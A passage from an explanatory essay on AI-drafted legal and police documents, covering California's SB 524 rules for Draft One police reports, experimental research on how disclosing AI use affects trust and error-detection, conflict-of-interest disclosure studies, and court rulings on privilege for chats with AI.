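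The Mississippi case also shows the value of keeping the original document. Wingate and Neals both removed their flawed orders from public view because they did not want people without lawyers to rely on them. Marking each order "withdrawn" would have served that purpose and left it available for comparison. Smith wrote that the Fifth Circuit was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have the first restraining order, a copy of which the state's lawyers had attached to a later motion.

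## Police reports written by AI and California's record-keeping law

The Fifth Circuit had Wingate's first order only by luck. California legislators wanted a more reliable record for police reports. Since January 2026, a police department whose officers draft reports with AI must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.

A police report is often the only official account of an incident, and it influences pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy, according to *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025). California's public defenders told legislators that prosecutors rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges.

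### From body camera to signed report

The most prominent drafting tool is Draft One. Its maker, Axon, also dominates the market for police body cameras, according to the ACLU (2024). Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that software transcribes the camera's audio, and the officer can request a draft five minutes after the recording stops. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident and the level of the charges, and chooses a length of up to about 800 words. They can also dictate or type extra details to include. Draft One then writes a first-person account in the officer's voice, with bracketed gaps for missing information. The officer edits it and types their name under a statement that it matches their recollection and, by default, that they are "willing to testify to the accuracy of this report."

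Draft One uses the body camera's audio but not its video. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, pointed out that if an officer saw something but didn't mention it aloud, "the body cam isn't going to know that". Axon therefore advises officers to narrate what they see and do, which gives them some control over the draft before it is written. If an officer shouts "stop resisting", the report may say that the person resisted even if the video shows otherwise.

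The software can also add things that nobody said. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 524* (2025), gives an example from health care, in which an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. An officer would find a false but plausible sentence like this much harder to notice than one about squirrels running a spy ring, which Draft One can insert to check that officers are reading.

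Departments can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words before submitting a report, but moving words around counts. Both safeguards are optional. Draft One is off by default for felonies and arrests, but departments can turn it on.

Authorship matters when the officer testifies, perhaps a year later. Most people would reread the report first, and some would remember little else. If the officer wrote that a man was "agitated", a defense lawyer can ask what the man did to give that impression. But if the software chose the word and the officer left it in, the officer may not remember anything that supports it, and may not realise this after reading the report several times.

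In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, became the first in the country to announce publicly that it would not accept AI-generated police reports, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025). In a memo obtained by GeekWire, a senior prosecutor, Daniel Clark, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The office's spokesperson told Fox 13 Seattle that it did not want a simple AI error to spoil good police work (*Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*). The concern is sensible, because a lawyer who finds such an error can ask what else the testifying officer failed to check.

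But prosecutors can refuse AI-written reports only when they know AI was used. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a complaint that a Seattle sergeant had used ChatGPT and Grammarly to help write internal reports. The sergeant admitted using AI, and the department had no AI policy at the time.

### The missing drafts

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, examined police reports, e-mails, department policies and Axon's manuals to see what records Draft One left. It found that the software saved neither the first draft nor any edited version. When an officer pasted the text into the department's own system and closed the window, the draft disappeared. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which sentences the software had written.

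This was deliberate. An Axon product manager told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and lawyers. By disclosure, he meant handing over documents in legal proceedings. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that an officer's successive drafts come from one author, while a Draft One report has two. That distinction seems right, because a sentence the officer deletes at least records something the officer once thought, while the AI drafts its account without having witnessed the events.

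Axon stated in a written response about transparency that its safeguards make the use of Draft One "visible at every stage". The logs partly supported this claim, because a department could check them to see whether an officer had used the tool for a given report. But a judge could not use them to find out whether the officer or the tool had written a particular paragraph.

EFF's records requests also showed that notices can help agencies find AI-drafted reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida put a notice on each one, so it could search for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs. Axon's current manual describes a usage report covering a whole department, so listing AI-drafted reports is probably less of a problem now.

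### What SB 524 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California bill on October 10, 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The text, in the State of California's *California SB 524*, combines all the main kinds of rule that courts have tried separately:

- **Notice.** Each agency must have a policy requiring the report to name every AI program used and to state prominently, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can go on each page or in the body of the text.
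- **Signature.** Under the same policy, the officer must sign to verify having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines this draft as the initial document "produced solely by artificial intelligence".
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used AI to create the report and which video and audio footage they used, if any.

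An officer who signs the report makes a stricter promise than a lawyer does under Rule 11, because the officer vouches for the facts and not just for a reasonable inquiry. However, the section contains no penalty for violations and no instruction to judges about a report whose first draft is missing.

An earlier version of the bill required the audit trail to identify anyone who changed the report, but legislators dropped this requirement. A reader can still compare the draft with the report to see what changed, but may not know whether the officer or a sergeant changed it.

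The law defines AI more narrowly than a reader of the notice would expect. The definition covers systems that draft a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It doesn't seem to cover ChatGPT when an officer types in rough notes and asks for a report, even though AI drafts that report too.

Utah's law, in force since May 7, 2025, would probably cover that officer. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 180* requires any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI to contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify having read and reviewed it for accuracy. The law covers more documents than California's, but it leaves less evidence about each one because the provision doesn't require the author to name the program or anyone to keep a draft.

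California's rule appears to have led Axon to change Draft One. After Newsom signed the bill, EFF pointed out that departments using Draft One could not comply unless officers saved the drafts themselves. Axon, which had deliberately designed the product not to store drafts, then announced a feature that retains the originals, and it attributes the change to new legislation in its manual. No disclosure rule for court filings seems to have achieved as much.

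The feature is off by default, and a department can still break the law after turning it on. One setting deletes a draft along with the recordings it came from, so a department that keeps reports longer than footage will lose the draft too early. Axon warns those departments not to use the setting.

### One changed word

Suppose an officer stops a man named Reyes, who has a stolen phone in his bag. The AI draft reads, "Reyes stated that he found the phone." The signed report is identical except that it has "took" instead of "found."

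If the report carries only a notice, Reyes's lawyer knows that AI wrote some of it. The lawyer can play the body-camera recording, and if Reyes says "found" on it, the report is wrong. But the officer can testify that the software made the mistake, and nobody can prove otherwise. EFF raised this problem when it argued for the bill. The problem matters because police departments may punish an officer much more severely for lying than for failing to catch a computer's mistake.

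With the draft, the lawyer can distinguish three situations:

| Recording | AI draft | Signed report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "found" | "found" | "took" | The officer made a correct draft wrong |
| "found" | "took" | "took" | The officer missed the AI's error |
| "took" | "found" | "took" | The officer corrected the AI's error |

The recording is enough to distinguish the last row from the other two, but only the draft distinguishes the first from the second. In the first row, the lawyer can ask why the officer replaced an accurate word with an incriminating one. In the second, the officer is still responsible for signing a false statement but has a believable explanation. The draft can also help an honest officer, because in the third row it is evidence of careful checking.

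The lawyer probably can't present the draft as an earlier, contradictory account by the officer, because under SB 524 a draft is not an officer's statement. This is reasonable, since the officer never said "found". The section itself also doesn't entitle the defense to a copy of the draft, so the lawyer would have to seek one through the ordinary rules on evidence.

A larger gap in the record is that Axon's logs show that an officer supplied extra details but do not store the details themselves. The officer might have typed "He told me he took it" before generating the draft. Draft One would work this into its narrative, and the saved draft would read "took". The case would then look like the second row, an AI error the officer missed, although the officer introduced the mistake. If the law is meant to separate the officer's words from the software's, agencies should also have to keep what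 the officer typed or dictated.

### Time saved and quality

Departments adopt these tools mainly to save time. Axon has advertised a claim by police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut the time spent writing reports by 82 percent. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that figure came from officers' own estimates.

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man's hand*, tested the claim in a preregistered randomized trial with 85 participants in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. Officers with access to the AI did not write reports any faster. This is a good reason to be wary of time savings estimated by officers themselves, such as the Fort Collins figure. But the trial covered only one department and a 2024 version of the software, so a newer tool might do better.

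The evidence on quality is mixed. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of a different system, describes a test in which experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted reports averaged slightly higher on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Users estimated that they saved about 22 minutes per report.

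A later experiment, co-authored by Adams, was less favourable. Ninety-two experienced police supervisors made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomized trial. They could not tell which reports had used AI, according to the ACLU of Oregon. Their overall ratings did not differ, but they rated the AI reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The accuracy result is suggestive at best, because a test of six qualities will fairly often produce one such result by chance. All six differences went against AI, but they are not independent evidence, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. The supervisors also rated how accurate the reports seemed, rather than checking them against the video.

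Supervisors approved AI and human reports at the same rate. If the AI reports really were less accurate, the supervisors' review did not filter them out.

In Britain, researchers evaluated the first version of an AI tool that Hertfordshire police used to turn interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the AI statements were, on average, less readable than officers' statements, and that the researchers found hallucinations.

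Anchorage's police tried Draft One but did not keep it because they found that it saved no time, according to EFF. But ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan, where the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. In July, San Diego's police asked companies for information about such tools despite California's law, McWhinney (2026) reports in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*.

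### Cost, stigma and unread drafts

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed SB 524. According to an analysis for the state Assembly, the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), the association expected high costs for labour, training and storage, partly because it thought agencies would have to keep every draft. The law requires them to keep only the first, and a page of text takes up almost no space compared with the hours of video that departments already store. The analysis estimated that about 600 agencies might together spend more than $150,000, or roughly $250 each. Cost is a weak objection even if the real figure is several times higher.

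The association also feared that officers would accidentally break the law by using a spell-checker. The definition mostly addresses this concern, since it covers systems that generate a narrative. A harder case is an officer who dictates a report and has AI polish it. The law seems to require the full notice then, even if the changes are trivial.

Its fear that defense lawyers would use the notice to discredit careful officers is more reasonable. Whether that tactic would work depends on how readers react to such labels. If the draft is kept, those officers can respond by pointing to the errors they fixed, which they could not do with a notice alone.

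The most serious objection is that the law may create a false sense of oversight. A department can keep thousands of drafts that nobody reads. Public defenders are often short of time, and a client may accept a plea bargain in the first week, before anyone has asked for the draft. A careless officer might also feel safer signing a report if the department seems to have a system for catching mistakes.

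Supporters can reply that a record doesn't have to be read every time to be useful. An officer who knows that a lawyer might compare the two versions has a reason to check the draft properly, and if an officer turns out to be dishonest, investigators can go back through years of reports. This is plausible, but it assumes departments keep the drafts.

Compliance should be easier to check in California than in Canada's Federal Court, which cannot tell how many filings involve undeclared AI. An auditor could find the Draft One requests in a department's logs and count how many of the resulting reports have a notice and a saved first draft. The logs would not include reports that officers drafted with ChatGPT on their own phones.

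## What experiments show about admitting AI use

Police officers' representatives in California feared that defense lawyers would use the state's AI notice to discredit careful officers. Experiments give this fear some support, since people often trust someone less after learning that they used AI, even when the work is identical. But judges who require declarations mostly want readers to check the text more effectively, and the evidence that labels achieve this is much weaker than the evidence that disclosure reduces trust.

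### Thirteen experiments on trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, two professors at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less.

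The two researchers also tried gentler wordings, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. The second wording is close to what Judge Wang's certification in Colorado requires, so a promise of human review may not protect a lawyer who admits using AI from losing trust. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a similar result from newsrooms, where readers reacted more strongly to learning that AI was involved than to any reassurance that a human had checked the work.

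*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on social media labels, found that the direction of the effect was the same whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Readers apparently do not excuse an admission because a rule required it. Familiarity with AI did not remove the penalty either, and Schilke and Reimann's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) reports that a positive view of technology reduced it only slightly. Its participants included legal analysts, who are closer to the readers of court papers than students are but don't decide cases.

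Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector. Admitting it therefore preserves more trust than getting caught, but less than staying silent and escaping notice. Suppose an admission lowers trust in a lawyer by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30. A lawyer who cares only about trust would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above two in three (20 divided by 30). The real chance is probably far lower for a lawyer who has checked every citation, so losing trust by admitting AI use would give lawyers in Canada's Federal Court another reason to stay silent.

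A follow-up experiment in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) gives a better idea of the size of the penalty. In it, 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. One group learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who didn't see the disclosure would trust him more than one who did about 63 percent of the time. With so few participants, the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large as this estimate, though a second experiment with the same design found the same pattern.

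Participants who saw the disclosure thought the director less authentic and less committed to his job, and his methods less typical. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. The penalty may also have been larger because the letter was a dismissal, which people expect a manager to handle with personal care. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticise AI use much less for practical or technical tasks, such as writing code, than for tasks that maintain relationships. A tenant's list of broken heaters seems closer to the practical kind than a judge's explanation of why someone must stay in prison.

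### Competence, laziness and hiring

Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University studied what colleagues think of workers who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way.

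*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an earlier summary of the research, reports that participants judged AI users lazier, less diligent and less competent than workers who got help from another source or no help at all. The penalty was therefore not simply for needing help. In a hiring task in which participants' choices affected their own pay, those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, adds that the penalty can lead employees to hide their AI use.

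In an experiment reported by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. They rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average if they believed AI had helped. Some of this suspicion could be reasonable if AI-assisted work were worse, but *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* rules out that explanation because the code was identical. A reviewer might fairly conclude that AI-assisted code reveals less about the engineer's own skill, but that doesn't justify the larger penalty that women and older workers received.

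*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* found a penalty for doctors too. Its 1,030 participants assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The comparison doctors denied using AI, whereas the director who did not disclose in the warehouse experiment said nothing about it. The doctors' result may therefore combine a penalty for admitting AI use with a reward for denying it. Judge Wang's rule creates the same contrast between admitting and denying, because every filing before her must say whether its authors used AI.

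### Experiments that found no penalty

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found in a preregistered experiment with 547 participants that people viewed a message more negatively when AI was involved, whether it had written the whole message or only assisted. Other experiments found no such effect. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, participants received a message from another player. Some learned that the player had written it with AI, some that the player had written it alone, and some learned nothing about its authorship. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The results for participants' stated trust were 37 times as likely if disclosure had no effect as if it had one, which is strong evidence of no effect. For an objective measure of trust, they were only four times as likely.

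*Man vs. machine* reports that readers of research blogs in eleven countries did not distrust AI-generated text when they knew who or what had written it. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) reports an experiment on short fiction in which authorship labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, originality or enjoyment. But readers thought stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write. A label can therefore change what readers think of an author's effort without changing what they think of the text. A judge could likewise be persuaded by a brief that declares AI use and still think less of the lawyer who filed it.

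Readers' assumptions about unlabeled text probably explain some of the disagreement. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers speculated about who had written research abstracts that had no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Readers rated abstracts written by humans and edited by AI highest for clarity, and fully AI-written ones lowest for quality and trust.

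Learning that AI helped with a text lowers readers' trust if they assumed a person wrote it, but raises their trust if they already suspected a chatbot and learn that it only edited the text. After years of reports about fake citations, judges may be more suspicious than the participants in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, so declaring minor AI use may reduce trust less in court than it did in the laboratory. Admitting that AI drafted the whole document would probably still reduce trust.

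The readers of a disclosure may be AI systems. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that AI systems reviewing research papers did not penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance. Some gave lower marks when authors said that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all gave lower marks when authors said that AI had done everything. A court that screened filings with such a system would need to check it for the same bias.

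### Do labels help readers find errors?

Readers can become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. Suppose they rate true statements 7 out of 10 for accuracy on average, and false ones 5. A label that lowers both averages by one point leaves the gap at two points, whereas a useful label would widen it.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that putting an AI label on human-written news headlines lowered readers' accuracy ratings and willingness to share by 0.12 to 0.20 points. The effect was about the same size for true and false headlines, and if anything slightly larger for true ones. Readers seemed to assume that AI had done everything, which a more precise declaration might correct.

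Labels can also affect how people read unlabeled material. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false. People also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. This resembles what psychologists call the implied truth effect, in which a warning on some items makes the rest more credible. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain to participants how they assigned the labels. In a court that receives as few declarations as Canada's, nearly all the AI-drafted filings would gain that extra credibility.

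For *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate short texts about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts had no label, some had an AI banner, and some had a panel that listed sources and showed how many of the text's claims had been verified.

| What readers saw | Rating of false text | Rating of true text | Gap |
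|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Readers who saw no label could not tell true text from false, while those who saw the banner apparently could. Zhang and colleagues found that readers rated true text higher with the banner than without it, yet they argue that such labels make readers discount accurate text.

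However, the design can't separate the banner's effect from the topic's. Every false text with a banner was about quantum computing, and so was every true text without one. The other true and false texts were about silk or matcha. If people rated texts on quantum computing roughly one point lower, the results would look nearly the same even if the banner had no effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every combination.

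The panel's effect is too large for this to explain. The panel was always accurate, though, because the researchers set it by hand. When they tested the software meant to calculate it, the software scored 0.535 at separating hallucinations from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance. Accurate evidence about the claims helped readers far more than information about authorship, but someone has to produce that evidence. In a brief, the equivalent would be a copy of each cited decision with the relevant passage marked.

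An AI label may not make a text less persuasive, even to readers who believe the label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a label made a text about a public policy seem less accurate and reduced readers' interest in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages changed participants' views by almost 10 percentage points, whether the label named AI or a human expert. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most of these participants believed the label. Their response may be reasonable, because a good argument is no worse for having come from a chatbot. But a judge who knows that AI drafted a misleading argument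 could still find it convincing.

### More time, more checking

Two laboratory studies measured how readers acted when they saw a label, as well as what they thought. In one, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), participants read news articles and decided whether to spend a token to see each article's source. They believed they had a limited number of tokens. They spent an average of 0.31 tokens per article with no disclosure, 0.42 with a one-line disclosure and 0.46 with a detailed one.

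The increase in token use may not reflect better scrutiny. Everyone read the articles without a disclosure in the first session, so they may have used more tokens later because they had grown used to the system. In interviews, 22 of the 34 participants included in the analysis said they had checked a source because the topic interested them, and only four mentioned AI. A token also showed only the original publisher's headline and logo, which would rarely expose an error. The researchers had excluded six other people who did not notice or read at least one disclosure, despite instructions to read it.

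The one-line disclosure did not reduce trust, but the detailed one did for lifestyle articles, even though it promised human review and gave an address for reporting errors. Half of the participants would have subscribed to the news outlet when they saw no disclosure, compared with 44 percent after the one-line version and 28 percent after the detailed one. The groups were small, and the overall drop was not quite statistically significant. Still, about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version. If lawyers face the same reaction, a judge who asks how they checked the AI's output may get more useful information than Canada's one-sentence declaration provides, but the lawyers who answer may also lose more trust.

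Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to study 32 software professionals as they reviewed code. Humans had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated, varying the labels so that some reviewers saw a section with the label and others saw it without. Reviewers spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60 percent longer when it was complex, but their eye movements did not suggest a more thorough inspection.

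The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure whether reviewers found them. Reviewers might have found more faults in the extra time, or the additional time might have reflected unease. They may also have spent some of it studying the label, which included the prompt that had supposedly generated the code. Fourteen reviewers used the prompt, some of them as a statement of what the code was meant to do.

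### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure could also make authors less careful, if they feel that a warning has passed some of the responsibility to the reader. The best-known evidence comes from conflicts of interest, where lawmakers have relied on disclosure almost everywhere (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, *The Limits of Transparency*).

In the central experiment of *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely suggested a value to them. The advisers had a conflict of interest when they were paid more if the estimate was too high. Only some estimators learned of this arrangement. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed gave more biased advice, and the estimators did not discount it enough.

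An invented example shows why both results matter. Suppose a jar contains $15. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggests $18, and the listener, cautious by habit, subtracts $1 and estimates $17. Once the conflict is disclosed, the adviser suggests $22, and the listener subtracts $3 and estimates $19. The error has doubled from $2 to $4 even though the listener has become more sceptical.

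In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore proposed and tested two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect listeners to discount their advice and so inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead someone they have warned.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that some suggest feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harm. They are unconvinced, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse,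 and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

These experiments apply only partly to AI. Their advisers profit from misleading estimates, but a lawyer gains nothing from a fake case, so strategic exaggeration has no obvious equivalent. Moral licensing might have one, because lawyers save time by checking less. A lawyer who has declared AI use may feel that the judge and the other side have been warned and can look up the cases themselves. Justice Diner of Canada's Federal Court came close to inviting this attitude when he said he hoped opposing counsel would do most of the checking. Researchers could test for this effect by having lawyers prepare briefs with AI, requiring only half of them to declare it, and counting the false citations each group left in.

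The trust experiments give little reason to think that readers blame the machine instead of the author. In Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, people who objected to a manager's use of ChatGPT in hiring criticized her. "She's outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology," one wrote. But losing someone's trust is different from being liable for a mistake. An experiment could reveal more about liability by asking mock jurors to set a fine for the same false citation with and without a declaration of AI use.

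### When an opponent is paid to look

Most readers in these experiments had little to gain from finding an error. An opposing lawyer has more to gain, and has the time and databases to look for one. If a label makes that lawyer spend even a few more minutes on a brief, the lawyer is more likely to find a fake case than a volunteer taking an extra glance at some code is to find a bug. But the label can improve scrutiny only where opponents would otherwise have been careless, as the minister's lawyers may have been in *Hussein*.

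An opponent has just as much reason to exploit the stigma. A defense lawyer can tell a jury that a police officer who used AI can't be trusted, whereas nobody in the warehouse experiment made that argument about a manager who used ChatGPT, so the penalty could be larger in court than in the laboratory. But court procedure gives the author a chance to answer, for example by producing the cited cases or, in California, the first draft of the police report. Judges also have to give reasons for most important decisions, and "the lawyer used AI" is a poor reason for rejecting a sound argument. These protections are weaker against unstated impressions, such as a judge's view of which party seems more credible.

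The coin-jar experiments differ most from litigation in that the listener heard from a single adviser and could not examine the jar. A judge hears from two sides with opposite interests, and each can inspect much of what the other relies on, so exaggerating is riskier. This holds only if both sides can afford to check. If a Bakersfield tenant declares AI use, the landlord's lawyer can use the declaration to choose which statements to attack. A tenant who receives the same declaration from the landlord learns that the brief may contain errors, but may not know how to find them.

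## How far the comparison between lawyer and AI system holds

People without lawyers may struggle to find the errors in an AI-drafted brief, because chatbots write bad arguments as fluently as good ones. When the American Bar Association defended undisclosed ghostwriting in 2007, it argued that judges would notice good help and that bad help would give a litigant no unfair advantage. It was thinking of lawyers, whose writing skill and legal knowledge usually go together, whereas a chatbot can produce a polished argument that rests on a nonexistent case.

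### Bad help that looks good

The association was wrong about bad help if a fake citation can get past a judge, as one did in the Georgia order against Hannah Payne. But this doesn't make authorship material. A judge who knows that a case does not exist will disregard it whether or not a chatbot invented it. Until the judge knows, someone has to look the case up, and a rule can require the filer to do that. Fake citations are therefore a good argument for a duty to check citations, but a weak one for a duty to disclose authorship.

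Disclosure is more useful for facts that nobody can look up in a database. If a chatbot invents a January complaint about the heating and the tenant doesn't notice the error, a landlord's lawyer who knows that AI drafted the tenant's account has a reason to ask where each date came from.

*The New Pro Se* (2026), a University of Miami study of about 2.8 million federal civil filings, provides some evidence on whether polished AI drafts give litigants an advantage. It looked closely at complaints in civil rights and some other statutory cases. Pro se complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely to end in dismissal, and those cases ended at earlier stages. The study found no evidence that win rates had improved.

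This gives the American Bar Association some support, because fluent writing does not seem to have won many cases. But people with weak cases may be more likely to use a chatbot, perhaps because lawyers have turned them down, so the drafting may not have caused the dismissals. The defendant may also have paid a lawyer to get the complaint dismissed, which is an unfair cost even if the judge wasn't misled.

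### Someone to discipline

Judge Brantley Starr wrote in his 2023 standing order that attorneys swear an oath to uphold the law and represent their clients, whereas AI programs are "[u]nbound by any sense of duty, honor, or justice". *The Legal Ethics of Generative AI* (Perlman, 2024) quotes the order at length.

The difference between a lawyer and an AI system matters most when something goes wrong. If a ghostwriting lawyer invents a case, the state can suspend the lawyer's licence and the client can sue for malpractice, but only if they know who the lawyer is. Naming a chatbot gives the judge nobody to summon, so a rule that requires filers to name their helper adds someone to hold responsible only when the helper is a person.

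A litigant who lost because of a chatbot's output might try to sue the company that makes it in a separate lawsuit, but the chatbot's disclaimers would probably make that lawsuit harder to win. When prosecutors in a 2026 fraud case asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Whatever the outcome of a lawsuit against the company, the judge in the original case could still penalise the person who signed the document.

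Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, thinks existing rules already deal with this problem for lawyers. In 2012 the American Bar Association changed the title of its rule on supervising nonlawyers, replacing "Assistants" with "Assistance", partly to cover nonhuman help. He compares AI output to the work of paralegals and inexperienced summer associates, which a lawyer also has to check. The comparison works well for a lawyer who signs a brief, but it doesn't help with pro se litigants because the supervision rule does not bind them.

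A document can also have both kinds of hidden author. A volunteer lawyer might ask a chatbot for a first draft, correct it and give it to the client to file. A declaration of AI use would reveal the chatbot but not the lawyer, who is the only helper a court could discipline. Under Judge Wang's rule in Colorado, which requires everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign, the court would learn about both.

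### Are chats with AI confidential?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice. A client who has to name a ghostwriting lawyer can therefore still keep their conversations with that lawyer secret. On February 10, 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether people can also keep their chats with AI systems secret.

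In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on possible defense strategies after learning that he was the target of an investigation. His lawyers had not told him to do so. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not an attorney and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities.

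Rakoff added that privilege requires a relationship with a professional who is "subject to discipline". He was quoting Ira Robbins, the law professor who surveyed states' ghostwriting rules in 2010. On this view, because there is no one to discipline, a chatbot's user takes all the blame for a bad draft and can't claim privilege for the conversation behind it.

In the other case, Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a lawsuit against the company Gilbarco in Michigan. The defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she replied that ChatGPT was only a "drafting tool" and that the defendants could not seek discovery of her thought process. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti agreed with her in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026) and wrote that the defendants' "preoccupation with Plaintiff's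 use of AI needs to abate".

Patti relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Telling an outsider usually destroys attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection lasts unless the material reaches an adversary or goes somewhere an adversary is likely to get it. Patti held that using ChatGPT did not end the protection, partly because AI programs are "tools, not persons". His ruling on this point carries a little less weight because he had already rejected the demand as too late.

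Neither judge treated a chatbot as a lawyer, but they disagreed about whose preparation the work-product doctrine covers. Rakoff limited it to material that lawyers prepare or request, or that would reveal their strategy, while Patti applied it to a litigant acting as her own lawyer.

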